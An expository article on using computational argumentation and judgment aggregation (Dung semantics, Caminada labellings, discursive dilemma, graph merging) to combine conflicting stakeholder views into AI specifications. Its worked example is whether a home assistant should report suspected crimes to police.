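# Computational argumentation for combining conflicting stakeholder views into AI specifications

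## What does it mean to settle an AI system's rules by argument?

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a disagreement as a graph. Each node is an argument, each arrow shows one argument attacking another, and a fixed rule determines which arguments a reasonable person could accept together. Most of the field's work concerns reasoning from incomplete or contradictory information. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) mentions four tools that a researcher designed for the Netherlands Police, including an inquiry system for detecting online trade fraud.

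Some researchers have proposed using the same methods for a more political task, writing the rules for an AI system when the people with a say in them disagree. An AI specification is any statement of how such a system should behave, whether a written constitution like those some developers train their models on, a set of norms or a rule base. A stakeholder is a person or body with a claim to influence the specification, such as a user, the developer, a regulator or a member of the public affected by the system.

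Many stakeholders have to share one specification. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a single stakeholder writes it, the result will favour that stakeholder. Relying on values that everybody shares doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the set of specific preferences common to all people is effectively empty, and the values that are generally accepted, like justice or welfare, are too coarse to direct a machine. Another option is to let different stakeholders set their own targets, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as removing the need for a unified target. That seems fine for an assistant's tone, but it fails for any rule that affects other people, and bitterly contested rules tend to be of that sort.

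The usual objection to voting on an AI system's rules is a technical one from social choice theory, which sets well-known limits on merging many orderings of values into one. A simpler objection is that a ballot records what people want but not their reasons. Liao and colleagues hold that a "yes" or "no" from each stakeholder is not enough, and they reject majority rule for moral questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the preference someone expresses in an elicitation exercise can diverge from both their own welfare and their considered view of what is good overall, so a vote count may not reflect either. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, call aggregation alone incomplete and want AI systems to bring value conflicts into the open.

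All of this supports keeping the reasons, but it doesn't show that a graph of reasons produces better rules. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also repeats the stronger claim that no single system can align fairly with several stakeholders. If that is true, argumentation has the same problem as voting.

### The reporting example

Researchers in the field have for years discussed questions such as whether a home assistant that overhears an apparent crime should tell the police. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) imagined a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and can do nothing, alert the adults, or alert both the adults and the police.

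By 2026 AI companies were facing a version of this problem in practice. OpenAI stated that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge over violent ideas she typed to the chatbot Claude. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that this account rests on an arrest report and that Anthropic has not confirmed the case. In another Florida case, OpenAI passed a user's threats against a former girlfriend to the FBI. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) compares that case to the Tarasoff litigation, in which a Californian court weighed a therapist's duty of confidentiality against a duty to protect the person a patient had threatened. In these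 cases software flagged the conversation and people reviewed it before the police became involved, so a rule that let the assistant itself decide whether to report a user would raise the stakes.

*ToolAlignBench* (2026) finds the same clash in AI agents that work in regulated industries: the organisation may want confidentiality, regulators may want wrongdoing reported, and no single behaviour is correct. Stripped to five arguments, the dispute over the home assistant looks like this:

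- A: The assistant should report suspected crimes to the police.
- B: The assistant mistakes jokes and fiction for threats.
- C: Reporting breaks the confidentiality that users were promised.
- B': The assistant's error rate is low.
- C': The promise of confidentiality excepts serious danger.

B and C both attack A. B and B' attack each other, and so do C and C'.

### Which arguments can stand together

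*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which. It defines a semantics as a rule that picks out the sets of arguments one may accept together. Each such set is called an extension.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member, so {B, C'} is conflict-free and {A, B} is not. A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. {B', C'} defends A, because B' attacks B and C' attacks C. {B'} alone does not defend A, because B' does not attack C. An argument can also defend itself, as B does by attacking B' in return.

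A set of arguments is admissible if it is free of conflict and defends all its members. Dung presents the theory as an account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. The reporting example has ten admissible sets, including the empty set.

Admissibility lets someone accept a set of arguments without accepting another argument that the set defends. For example, {B', C'} is admissible and defends A but does not include it. A complete extension is an admissible set that includes every argument it defends. If F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, then a complete extension is a conflict-free set S with F(S) = S. Adding A to {B', C'} gives the complete extension {A, B', C'}.

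The other semantics select among the complete extensions:

- The grounded extension is the smallest. To compute it, start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add whatever those defend, and repeat until nothing new appears. In the reporting example the procedure stops before it starts, because each of the five arguments has an attacker. The grounded extension is empty.
- The preferred extensions are the largest. Here there are four: {B, C}, {B, C'}, {B', C} and {A, B', C'}. Dung proved that every framework has at least one.
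- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. All four preferred extensions of the example are stable. Some frameworks have no stable extension at all, for instance one that consists of a single argument attacking itself.

"Smallest" and "largest" compare sets by inclusion, not by number of members. So {B, C} and {A, B', C'} can both qualify, even though the second has more members, because neither contains the other.

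An extension lists only the accepted arguments. In *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* (2006), Caminada instead labels every argument *in* (accepted), *out* (rejected) or *undecided*. An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Otherwise it is undecided. Caminada proved that the labellings that meet these conditions match the complete extensions one-to-one, and that each of Dung's other semantics corresponds to a further restriction on these labellings.

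| Semantics | As a set of arguments | As a labelling | In the reporting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | admissible, and contains all it defends | obeys both conditions | nine extensions |
| Grounded | smallest complete extension | complete, with undecided as large as possible | the empty set |
| Preferred | largest admissible set | complete, with in as large as possible | {B, C}, {B, C'}, {B', C}, {A, B', C'} |
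| Stable | conflict-free, and attacks everything outside | complete, with nothing undecided | the same four |

The conflict between B and B' can end with B labelled in, B' labelled in, or both labelled undecided. The conflict between C and C' has the same three possible outcomes, which gives nine complete extensions. These outcomes determine A's label, which is in for one extension, out for five and undecided for three. The theory doesn't assign weights to the extensions, so these counts can't be read as odds against reporting.

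New evidence can defeat A more easily than it can establish it. Suppose an independent audit finds that a third of the assistant's alarms concern jokes or films. Call this argument D. It attacks B', and nothing attacks it, so D is in, B' is out, B is in and A is out. The grounded extension is now {B, D}, and the case for reporting has failed even though nobody has settled the question of confidentiality. If the audit goes the other way and D attacks B instead, B is out and B' is in, but A stays undecided because C is still undecided. Whoever drew the graph put the burden of proof on reporting, since A is accepted only if every objection to it is defeated. A graph built around "the assistant should stay silent" could have put the burden on silence. Rejecting A means that this case for reporting fails, but it doesn't yet produce a rule, because the graph contains no argument for any particular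 alternative.

The choice of semantics matters just as much. On the original five arguments, grounded semantics accepts none, while preferred semantics yields four alternative sets, one of which includes reporting. Liao and colleagues concede that argumentation can end in such ties, but reply that social choice can too, and that argumentation makes outcomes easy to explain.

One could accept the arguments or conclusions that all the preferred extensions share, but Caminada is wary of that. He gives the example of Lars, who has a Norwegian mother and a Dutch father, and supposes that nobody can hold both nationalities. Norwegians and the Dutch both like ice-skating, so Lars likes ice-skating whichever argument about his nationality wins. Preferred semantics accepts this conclusion, while grounded semantics leaves it undecided because neither argument is safe from the other. Caminada thinks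 that leaving both arguments undecided is coherent, and that "it accepts too little" is a weak reason to rule it out. For a specification, somebody has to decide before the computation begins whether it is enough that every camp can reach a clause by some argument, or whether the clause needs a reason that withstands every objection.

### Abstract and structured arguments

These definitions don't depend on the content of the arguments. In Dung's theory an argument's role is "solely determined by its relations to other arguments", and frameworks of this kind are called *abstract*. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, place them in the middle of a three-step process. The first step builds arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, the second applies a semantics to the graph, and the third reads off the conclusions of the accepted arguments.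 Dung's theory covers the second step, and Baroni and colleagues consider it an oversimplification to treat that step as a self-sufficient tool.

*Structured* argumentation also covers the first step. Its arguments have premises, inferences and a conclusion, and these parts determine which arguments attack which. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective written 25 years after Dung's paper of the same title, explains how the methods differ in their building blocks. Assumption-based argumentation derives claims from assumptions using rules. The ASPIC+ formalism separates strict rules, which have no exceptions, from defeasible rules, which allow them.

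An argument's structure shows what kind of attack an arrow stands for. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre distinguish rebutting an argument's conclusion, undermining one of its premises, and undercutting the step from premise to conclusion. On a natural reading, B undercuts A, because it is a reason against treating this assistant's suspicion as a good sign of a crime, not against telling the police about crimes. C is closer to a rebuttal, since it supports the opposite conclusion. But two arguments with opposite conclusions normally attack each other, so a structured method might well add an arrow from A back to C. The extra arrow is harmless in this example, where all nine complete extensions stay the same. In a bigger graph, a missing arrow might change the extensions, and an abstract framework offers no way to check whether somebody left one out.

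Adding structure to the arguments takes work, because someone has to write down the rules and assumptions behind them. Stakeholders who could follow a diagram of five arguments may not be able to follow those rules and assumptions.

### Three stakeholders, one graph

In the reporting example, three stakeholders could agree on what the five arguments are and which ones attack which, but still accept different arguments. The maker accepts B and C', so it believes that the detector is unreliable but that the promise of confidentiality makes room for emergencies. The user accepts B' and C. The regulator accepts A, B' and C'.

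| | A | B | B' | C | C' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | out | in | out | out | in |
| User | out | out | in | in | out |
| Regulator | in | out | in | out | in |

Each row is one of the four preferred extensions, so none of the three is confused. Caminada calls such a labelling a subjective but reasonable point of view. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with four jurors in a murder case who have identical evidence and can evaluate it in three consistent ways.

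If the maker, the regulator and the user voted on the reporting rule, it would lose two to one. The maker and the user would both vote against it, but for different reasons. The maker's objection is technical, and a more accurate detector would remove it. The user's objection is about what the promise covers, so better accuracy wouldn't change it, though clearer terms of service might. A drafter who sees only the vote count can't tell which objection to work on. The labellings show that the maker and the regulator disagree about a factual question an audit could answer, while the regulator and the user disagree about how to read a promise.

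The labellings still have to be combined, and Awad and colleagues warn that a group can reach an inconsistent verdict even when each member's verdict is consistent, a problem related to the discursive dilemma in the theory of collective judgment. A collective verdict also doesn't have to change anyone's mind. The 25-year retrospective distinguishes accepting from believing, since a person may accept a supreme court's decision while thinking it wrong.

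These three stakeholders differ only over verdicts. Real disputes often go deeper, and the kind of disagreement determines which method can handle it. A privacy group might deny that C' answers C, because it doesn't count an exception buried in the small print as an exception. Its graph then has different attacks from the regulator's, and someone has to reconcile the graphs before comparing verdicts. A victims' charity might argue that early reports have prevented violence. This argument supports A but attacks nothing, so a framework with only attacks can't represent it. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) uses graphs with attacks, supports and numerical strengths to look for terms on which people in conflict could agree. People can also agree on the whole graph but disagree over values. Someone who ranks safety above privacy may hold that C, an appeal to privacy, is too weak to defeat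 A. Some stakeholders bring norms instead of arguments, such as a statute that requires the reporting of certain threats or a company policy that forbids disclosing what customers say at home. The system then has to construct arguments from the norms before it can work out which arguments stand.

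## How are different verdicts on the same arguments combined?

The maker, the user and the regulator agree on the graph in the reporting example but label it differently, so a drafter needs a way to combine the three labellings into one. The obvious way is to vote on each argument separately. Rahwan and Tohmé proposed this rule in 2010 and called it argument-wise plurality. Awad, Booth and colleagues worked out its properties in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014). Each person submits a complete labelling, and each argument gets the label (in, out or undecided) that has strictly more votes than either other label. If two labels tie for first place on any argument, the rule gives no result.

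| Argument | Votes for in | Votes for out | Label by plurality | Label its attackers require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report suspected crimes | 1 | 2 | out | in |
| B: it mistakes jokes for threats | 1 | 2 | out | out |
| B': its error rate is low | 2 | 1 | in | in |
| C: reporting breaks a promise | 1 | 2 | out | out |
| C': the promise excepts danger | 2 | 1 | in | in |

The group rejects reporting and also rejects both objections to it. That isn't a legal labelling, because an argument can be out only if one of its attackers is in. A specification drafted from this vote would forbid the assistant to report, and its explanatory notes would state that the detector is accurate and that the promise of confidentiality allows reports.

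In other respects the rule works well. It gives every person the same weight and treats all arguments alike, it never assigns a label that nobody chose, and extra votes for a winning label can't make it lose. It also never accepts two arguments when one attacks the other. Suppose that two such arguments, A and B, both won. Anyone who accepts one must reject the other, so each has at least as many rejections as the other has acceptances. Since B won, it has more acceptances than rejections. A therefore has more rejections than acceptances, so it can't have won.

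So the group never contradicts itself outright, but it can reject an argument without accepting any reason against it. When nobody is undecided, this is the only way the rule fails. Undecided votes allow other failures. Suppose one person trusts the detector but is undecided about the promise, another trusts the exception in the promise but is undecided about the detector, and a third accepts both replies. B and C are then each out by two votes to one. A should be in, because all its attackers are out, but it is undecided, also by two votes to one.

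### The discursive dilemma

The same problem is well known outside argumentation, in the field of judgment aggregation. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014) defines the field as a mathematical theory of how opinions about logically connected issues can, or cannot, become one collective stance. Kornhauser and Sager raised the problem with a court that has to decide whether someone is liable for breach of contract. *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* (Caminada and Pigozzi, 2011) uses the example of three politicians who will support rescuing a bank if and only if its survival is critical and nationalising it is legal. One thinks that survival is critical but nationalisation illegal, one thinks the reverse, and one thinks that both conditions hold. Each condition therefore has majority support, but two of the three politicians oppose the rescue, a conflict called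 the discursive dilemma.

The reporting example has the same structure. When nobody is undecided, A is in exactly when B' and C' are both in, so the stakeholders are in effect voting on whether the error rate is low, whether the promise excepts serious danger, and whether to report. A majority votes yes on each of the first two questions and no on reporting.

Any two of these answers are consistent, but all three together are not. Two majorities always share at least one member, and since that person's views are consistent, the two majority positions must be consistent too. Three majorities may have no member in common, as here, where the user and the regulator trust the detector, the maker and the regulator accept the exception, and the maker and the user oppose reporting. Majority voting can therefore produce inconsistent results whenever the agenda contains three or more propositions that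 conflict only when taken together. Most rules with more than one condition will produce such an agenda.

### Why a better vote count doesn't help

One might hope that plurality is just a crude rule and that a cleverer one would avoid the problem. Awad and colleagues proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It gives a result for every combination of complete labellings that produces no tie.
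- It ignores who submitted which labelling (*anonymity*).
- It gives two arguments the same label whenever the same people vote the same way on both (*weak systematicity*).
- It gives an argument a label only if at least one person did (*supportiveness*).
- Its result is always a complete labelling (*collective rationality*).

The theorem is that for some graphs no such rule exists when the number of people is a multiple of three. The proof uses the graph from the reporting example, with exactly the labellings of the maker, the user and the regulator.

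In the proof, one person accepts A and two reject it, and the same is true of B and C. The arguments differ only in who accepts them, which anonymity makes irrelevant, so weak systematicity requires all three to have the same label. They can't all be in, because B attacks A, or all out, because A is out only if B or C is in. Supportiveness rules out the remaining label, undecided, because nobody voted for it.

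Changing the size of the group does little to avoid the problem. For even-sized groups, Awad and colleagues proved a similar theorem about rules that must also handle ties. It replaces supportiveness with the weaker requirement of unanimity, under which the group must adopt any labelling that everyone submits. Neither theorem covers a panel of five, but plurality still rejects A, B and C together if two members think like the maker, two like the user and one like the regulator.

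A drafter can instead change the graph before the vote. Awad and colleagues showed that plurality voting always gives a legal result if no argument has more than one attacker that could be undecided. A has two such attackers, B and C. Suppose the independent audit finds that the assistant's alarms are reliable, which adds an unattacked argument against B. B is then out for everyone, and only C is still open. The maker opposed reporting only because of the detector, so the maker now has to accept A. The group votes two to one for reporting and two to one against C, so its verdict for reporting is supported by its rejection of both B and C.

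This suggests settling the factual questions before voting. That works here because one of the two disputes is factual. A clause with two unresolved objections of principle would still fail the condition, and no audit could resolve either objection.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

If the graph has to stay as it is, one option is a *premise-based* procedure, in which the group votes only on the reasons and derives the conclusion from them. B' beats B and C' beats C, both by two to one, so A is in and the assistant reports. This outcome matches the regulator's labelling exactly, although two of the three stakeholders oppose reporting.

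In a *conclusion-based* procedure, the group votes only on A. It rejects A by two to one, so the assistant does not report. But the group has no coherent set of reasons to give, because every complete labelling that rejects A and leaves nothing undecided accepts B or C, and a majority rejects each of them. A specification that records only the conclusion is no more informative than a vote count, and it doesn't show whether a better detector should end the ban.

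Premise-based voting can even override a unanimous verdict. A third objection to reporting might be that users have no way to contest a report, with the reply that an appeals process exists. If each of the three stakeholders accepts a different objection and rejects the other two, all three oppose reporting. Yet each objection loses by two to one, so under premise-based voting the assistant must report. Caminada and Pigozzi discuss a court case with this problem, which the economist Nehring called the Paretian dilemma. Nehring proved that every reasonable procedure that decides by reasons can override a unanimous verdict.

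Nehring doesn't think this is always a defect. If the evidence for each premise has no bearing on the others, everything the judges know about the outcome is already in their votes on the premises, and the group may rightly overrule a conclusion its members share. Unanimity should bind a group whose members have a shared self-interest in the outcome, but the group can override it when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. By that test, premise-based voting suits a panel of experts assessing a detector and a contract, but it is much less suitable for the users, who have to live with the assistant.

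Someone also has to decide which arguments are premises. This is easy in the five-argument graph, where A attacks nothing. But a structured method might add an attack from A back to C, and then the group could no longer settle C without considering A.

### Outcomes that contradict nobody

Caminada and Pigozzi argue that consistency is not enough. If the politician who thought the bank critical changes his mind, the majorities agree that nationalisation is legal, that the bank's survival is not critical, and that there should be no rescue. These verdicts are consistent, but the colleague who believes that both conditions hold must defend a decision he thinks is wrong. Caminada and Pigozzi want every member to be able to defend the group's position without arguing against their own beliefs.

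Two labellings are *compatible* if no argument is labelled in by one and out by the other. An argument that one labelling leaves undecided can have any label in the other. A stricter relation is that one labelling is *less or equally committed* than another, which holds if every argument it labels in or out has the same label in the other.

Caminada and Pigozzi present their three operators as ways of running a meeting. In the *sceptical* version, the chair goes through the arguments one at a time. The group accepts an argument if everybody accepts it, rejects it if everybody rejects it, and is otherwise undecided. The chair then checks whether the group can justify these verdicts. An accepted argument becomes undecided unless all its attackers are rejected, and a rejected one becomes undecided unless some attacker is accepted. Each change can remove the justification for another verdict,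 so the chair repeats the check until nothing changes. The order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which is the most committed admissible labelling in which all members share every acceptance and rejection.

The *credulous* version makes it easier for an argument to get a verdict. The group accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and rejects an argument if at least one member rejects it and nobody accepts it. The chair then makes the same check as before. The result is compatible with every member's labelling, but it may include verdicts on arguments that some members were undecided about.

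The *super-credulous* version starts from the credulous result and extends it. An undecided argument becomes accepted if all its attackers are rejected, and rejected if at least one attacker is accepted. The chair repeats this until no more undecided arguments can be settled.

In the reporting example, all three meetings end with every argument undecided. Each argument has at least one supporter and at least one opponent, so the opening round produces no verdicts for the check to remove or the building round to build on. This result is the grounded labelling, which can be computed from the graph without the stakeholders' submissions.

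The operators give different results when people disagree less and abstain more. Suppose the only participants are an engineer and a lawyer. The engineer trusts the detector and has no view about the promise, while the lawyer thinks the promise allows reports and has no view about the detector.

| | A | B | B' | C | C' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | undecided | out | in | undecided | undecided |
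| Lawyer | undecided | undecided | undecided | out | in |
| Sceptical outcome | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Credulous outcome | undecided | out | in | out | in |
| Super-credulous outcome | in | out | in | out | in |

The credulous outcome is admissible but not complete, because it defends A without accepting it. The super-credulous operator completes the outcome by accepting A, so the assistant reports suspected crimes to the police even though neither participant accepted that it should. This doesn't contradict either participant, because neither had rejected A.

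Whether this is a good result depends on why the two abstained. If the engineer meant "that is a legal question, ask the lawyer", the operator has pooled their knowledge correctly. If the engineer meant "I doubt anyone could read the promise that way with confidence", the operator has overridden a reservation. The undecided label covers both meanings. Caminada and Pigozzi think the super-credulous operator is probably the most credulous one that is still reasonable. When a rule can send police to someone's home, a drafter would at least want to ask people what their abstentions meant.

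The sceptical operator has the opposite weakness: it can discard a verdict everyone shares. Suppose two stakeholders reject the proposal that the assistant should alert the neighbours, one because only the police should be told and the other because only the user should be told. These objections attack each other as well as the proposal. The operator rejects the proposal in the opening round because both stakeholders do. But the group is undecided between the objections, so the check finds no accepted attacker and the proposal becomes undecided. The case resembles Caminada's example of Lars, who likes ice-skating whichever nationality he has. In defence of the operator, Caminada and Pigozzi cite the philosopher Horty's view that a conclusion people reach by conflicting routes is less secure than one with a common argument behind it. That is a fair point about evidence, but it seems weaker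 for a specification, because two people who both want a prohibition will usually want to keep it even if they never agree on why.

All three operators take a set of distinct labellings as input, so a thousand users with identical views count once, and a single dissenter can block any verdict. A participant who is undecided about everything leaves the whole group undecided about everything under the sceptical operator, but has no effect under the credulous and super-credulous operators. In a public consultation with thousands of participants, at least one person will accept and another will reject almost any contested argument, so all three operators will return little more than the grounded labelling.

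*A Dialectical Approach for Argument-Based Judgment Aggregation* (Caminada and Booth, 2016) turns the aggregation operators into discussion games, in which a structured exchange of moves establishes an argument's collective label.

### Could everybody do better?

A compatible outcome isn't necessarily a popular one. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no available alternative is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. In *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation*, Awad and colleagues tested the three operators against this standard. (They also tested whether people can gain by misreporting their views, which they usually can.)

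People submit only a labelling, not a ranking of all possible labellings, so the test needs an assumption about preferences. Awad and colleagues assume that each person likes their own labelling best and prefers others the closer they are to it. They define closeness in eight ways, by combining three choices:

- The unit can be a single argument or an *issue*, which is a group of arguments whose labels always change together. The reporting example has three issues: B with B', C with C', and A alone.
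- A person may prefer a labelling only if its disagreements with their own are a subset of the alternative's disagreements, or may simply count disagreements and prefer the lower total.
- Undecided may be as far from in as out is, or it may lie halfway between them.

Only the choice between subsets and counting affects which operators pass.

| How people compare outcomes | Sceptical | Credulous | Super-credulous |
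|---|---|---|---|
| By subsets of disagreements (four classes) | Pareto optimal | Pareto optimal | Pareto optimal |
| By number of disagreements (four classes) | Pareto optimal | can fail | can fail |

The sceptical operator passes the test even when people judge closeness in different ways. The credulous operator can fail, for example when three people each have a firm view on a different one of three unconnected questions and no view on the other two. It settles all three questions, so each person gets one verdict they wanted and two they had no basis for. If they count disagreements, all three would prefer to leave everything undecided, so the operator fails. If they compare disagreements by subsets, no one can rank the two outcomes, because leaving everything undecided would lose each person the one verdict they cared about, so the operator passes.

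Awad and colleagues conclude that the sceptical operator is superior for most classes of preference, but they judge the two operators against different alternatives. They compare the sceptical outcome only with admissible labellings that are at most as committed as everybody's own, and the credulous outcome with all admissible labellings compatible with everybody's. Comparing both outcomes within the wider set can reverse the ranking. Suppose the three people now each have firm views on two of the three questions, a different two each, and agree wherever their views overlap. The sceptical operator leaves every question undecided because someone is undecided on each, so its outcome differs from each person's labelling on two questions. The credulous operator settles all three questions, and its outcome differs from each person's labelling on only one. All three people would prefer the credulous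 outcome, which contradicts none of them.

In the reporting example, the only labelling compatible with all three stakeholders leaves everything undecided, so it is Pareto optimal simply because it has no alternatives. If we also allow the other complete labellings, we can compare them by counting the arguments on which they differ from each stakeholder's labelling, with every mismatch counting equally. The undecided labelling differs from each stakeholder's on five arguments. The regulator's labelling differs from the maker's on three and from the user's on three, so all three stakeholders would prefer it to the undecided one. If we instead treat undecided as halfway between in and out, a clash between in and out counts double. The regulator's labelling is then at distance six from the maker's and the user's, while the undecided labelling is at distance five, so the maker and the user would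 prefer to leave everything undecided. Whether stakeholders prefer deadlock therefore depends on how much they dislike it compared with losing, which can't be inferred from their labellings.

Some deadlock may be worth accepting. Awad and colleagues point to juries, whose members all share legal or moral responsibility for the verdict, and cite evidence that people prefer more conservative procedures when a decision may inflict personal harm. A mistaken police report can cause such harm, but so can an assistant's failure to report an assault it heard being planned.

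An assistant also can't act on an undecided label. When it overhears an apparent threat, it either contacts the police or does not, so someone has to choose a default. If the default is silence, the maker and the user get the conduct they wanted without agreeing on a reason for it, and the regulator has to defend a rule that contradicts its own labelling. If the default is to report, the maker and the user have to defend a rule that contradicts theirs. Passing each case to a human reviewer only moves the dispute to the reviewer's instructions. Either definite default therefore contradicts someone, although the combined labelling contradicts nobody, and the three operators don't help in choosing between silence and reporting.

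## What if stakeholders disagree about which arguments conflict?

Every procedure so far starts from one graph that everybody accepts, but stakeholders may have different graphs. In the reporting example, the maker and the regulator think that C (reporting breaks a promise) and C' (the promise excepts serious danger) attack each other. In the privacy group's graph, C attacks C' but nothing attacks C, so the grounded extension is {C}, and the argument for reporting (A) is out. The user has never read the terms and doesn't know that C' exists.

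In *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems* (2007), Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues give two reasons not to vote on accepted arguments in such a case. A vote makes sense only if everyone has considered the same arguments, and it ignores the attacks once each person has worked out their extensions. They also reject the simplest way of combining the graphs, which is to keep every attack that anyone has drawn. If 999 people think one argument doesn't attack another and one person thinks it does, the combined graph contains the attack.

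### Merging by distance

Their own method first expands each person's graph to include every argument anyone has raised. For every ordered pair of arguments, the expanded graph records an attack, a non-attack or ignorance. If someone knows both arguments and drew no arrow, that counts as a judgment that there is no attack. For pairs that include an unfamiliar argument, Coste-Marquis and colleagues mainly use *consensual expansion*. The person adopts the view of those who know both arguments if they all agree, and counts as ignorant if they don't. If nobody knows both arguments, the method assumes no attack. Everyone who knows C' thinks that C attacks it, so the user's graph gains that arrow. They disagree about whether C' attacks C, so the user counts as ignorant about that attack.

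The method then finds the graphs closest to all the expanded ones. The *edit distance* between two graphs adds 1 for every pair where one has an attack and the other a non-attack, and 0.5 for every pair where only one of them is ignorant. These four stakeholders differ only over the arrow from C' to C, so the choice is between a graph with that arrow and one without it.

| Distance from | Graph with the arrow | Graph without the arrow |
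|---|---|---|
| Maker | 0 | 1 |
| Regulator | 0 | 1 |
| Privacy group | 1 | 0 |
| User | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

Minimising the sum keeps the arrow, which leaves the grounded extension empty. Minimising the maximum gives a tie, so the method returns both graphs. *Leximax* sorts each column from largest to smallest and compares the entries in order. It keeps the arrow because (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5, 0) tie on the first entry and the former has the smaller second entry. The sum follows the majority, while the maximum and leximax are meant to avoid a result that is far from any one stakeholder's view.

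When several graphs tie, the group must still decide whether an argument has to be acceptable in all of them, in most, or in just one. Under preferred semantics, C belongs to some extension of each of the two graphs that tie on the maximum, while A belongs to an extension only if the graph includes the arrow.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues proved that merging by edit distance with consensual expansion keeps every attack and every non-attack that somebody asserts and nobody disputes. This gives a lot of power to anyone who introduces a new argument. Suppose the privacy group adds the argument that recording people at home is unlawful, and says it attacks A. Nobody else has considered the argument, so nobody has disputed the attack. Everyone's expanded graph then includes it, and A is rejected. Treating the other stakeholders as ignorant doesn't prevent this if the group minimises the sum of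 distances, because the one informed opinion still decides the result. Coste-Marquis and colleagues defend consensual expansion for groups whose members have at least some confidence in one another, which a company and its critics may lack. It seems safer to show everyone all the arguments before anyone says which ones attack which.

### Voting on the arrows

Once everyone has considered the same arguments, minimising the sum is the same as taking a majority vote on each possible attack, and a tied vote produces both versions. Majority voting is one of the *quota rules*, which include an attack if at least a fixed number of people support it. The rule is called nomination if the quota is one person, and unanimity if it is everyone. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) studies such rules for graphs in general, including preference rankings, where an edge means that one option is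 at least as good as another.

Voting on arrows can go wrong even when each person's graph is simple. Suppose a, b and c are three studies of the assistant's error rate, and an arrow from one study to another means that the first study's findings discredit the second.

| | Attacks | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| First person | a attacks b, b attacks c | {a, c} |
| Second person | b attacks c, c attacks a | {a, b} |
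| Third person | c attacks a, a attacks b | {b, c} |
| Majority | a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a | empty |

None of the three individual graphs contains a cycle, and each person accepts two studies. But every attack has two supporters, so the majority graph is a cycle in which every study is attacked. Even under preferred semantics, the group can't accept any of them. For example, to defend a against c, the group would have to accept b, but a attacks b.

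A vote on the studies themselves gives the opposite result. Each study has two people who accept it, so all three win, although nobody thinks all three can be accepted together. When people share a graph, plurality voting never accepts two arguments if one attacks the other, but this guarantee doesn't hold when their graphs differ.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle for elections in 1785. Adding one arrow to each person's graph turns it into a full ranking. The first person's new arrow goes from a to c, the second's from b to a, and the third's from c to b, which gives the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Majorities still put a above b, b above c, and c above a. As in the discursive dilemma, this happens because no one belongs to all three majorities.

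Arrow's theorem shows that other rules besides majority voting have this problem. In Endriss and Grandi's version, people rank at least three options, with ties allowed. The rule must keep every edge that everyone has, add no edge that nobody has, decide each edge based only on who has it, and always return a proper ranking. Only a dictatorship, which copies one fixed person's ranking, meets all these conditions.

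The theorem doesn't carry over directly to arguments, because a graph of attacks doesn't have to be a ranking. It can leave arguments unconnected and contain cycles. The original reporting example has two cycles, one between B and B' and one between C and C'. So the question for argumentation is which features of people's graphs are preserved when a rule combines them.

### What survives aggregation

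Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, answer it for a long list of features. A rule *preserves* a property if the combined graph has it whenever every individual graph does. Their theorems use these conditions on rules:

- *Unanimous*: the rule includes every attack that everyone supports.
- *Grounded*: it includes only attacks that someone supports. (This has nothing to do with the grounded extension.)
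- *Independent*: whether it includes an attack depends only on who supports that attack.
- *Neutral*: it treats two attacks alike if they have the same supporters.
- *Anonymous*: it doesn't matter who submitted which graph.
- *Monotonic*: extra support never removes an attack from the result.

Only the quota rules meet all six. A person has a *veto* if no attack gets into the result without that person's support.

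| Property that every individual graph has | Rules that preserve it | Conditions of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| A given set is conflict-free | every grounded rule | none |
| A given set is admissible | only nomination | at least 4 arguments; unanimous, grounded, independent, anonymous, monotonic |
| A given set is a stable extension | nomination does | none |
| A given set is the grounded or the ideal extension | only dictatorships | at least 4 arguments; unanimous, grounded, independent |
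| A given set is a complete, preferred or semi-stable extension | only dictatorships | at least 5 arguments; unanimous, grounded, independent |
| A given argument is acceptable | only dictatorships | at least 4 arguments; unanimous, grounded, independent |
| The grounded extension is not empty | only rules that give someone a veto | at least as many arguments as people; neutral, independent |
| There are no cycles | only rules that give someone a veto | at least as many arguments as people; neutral, independent |

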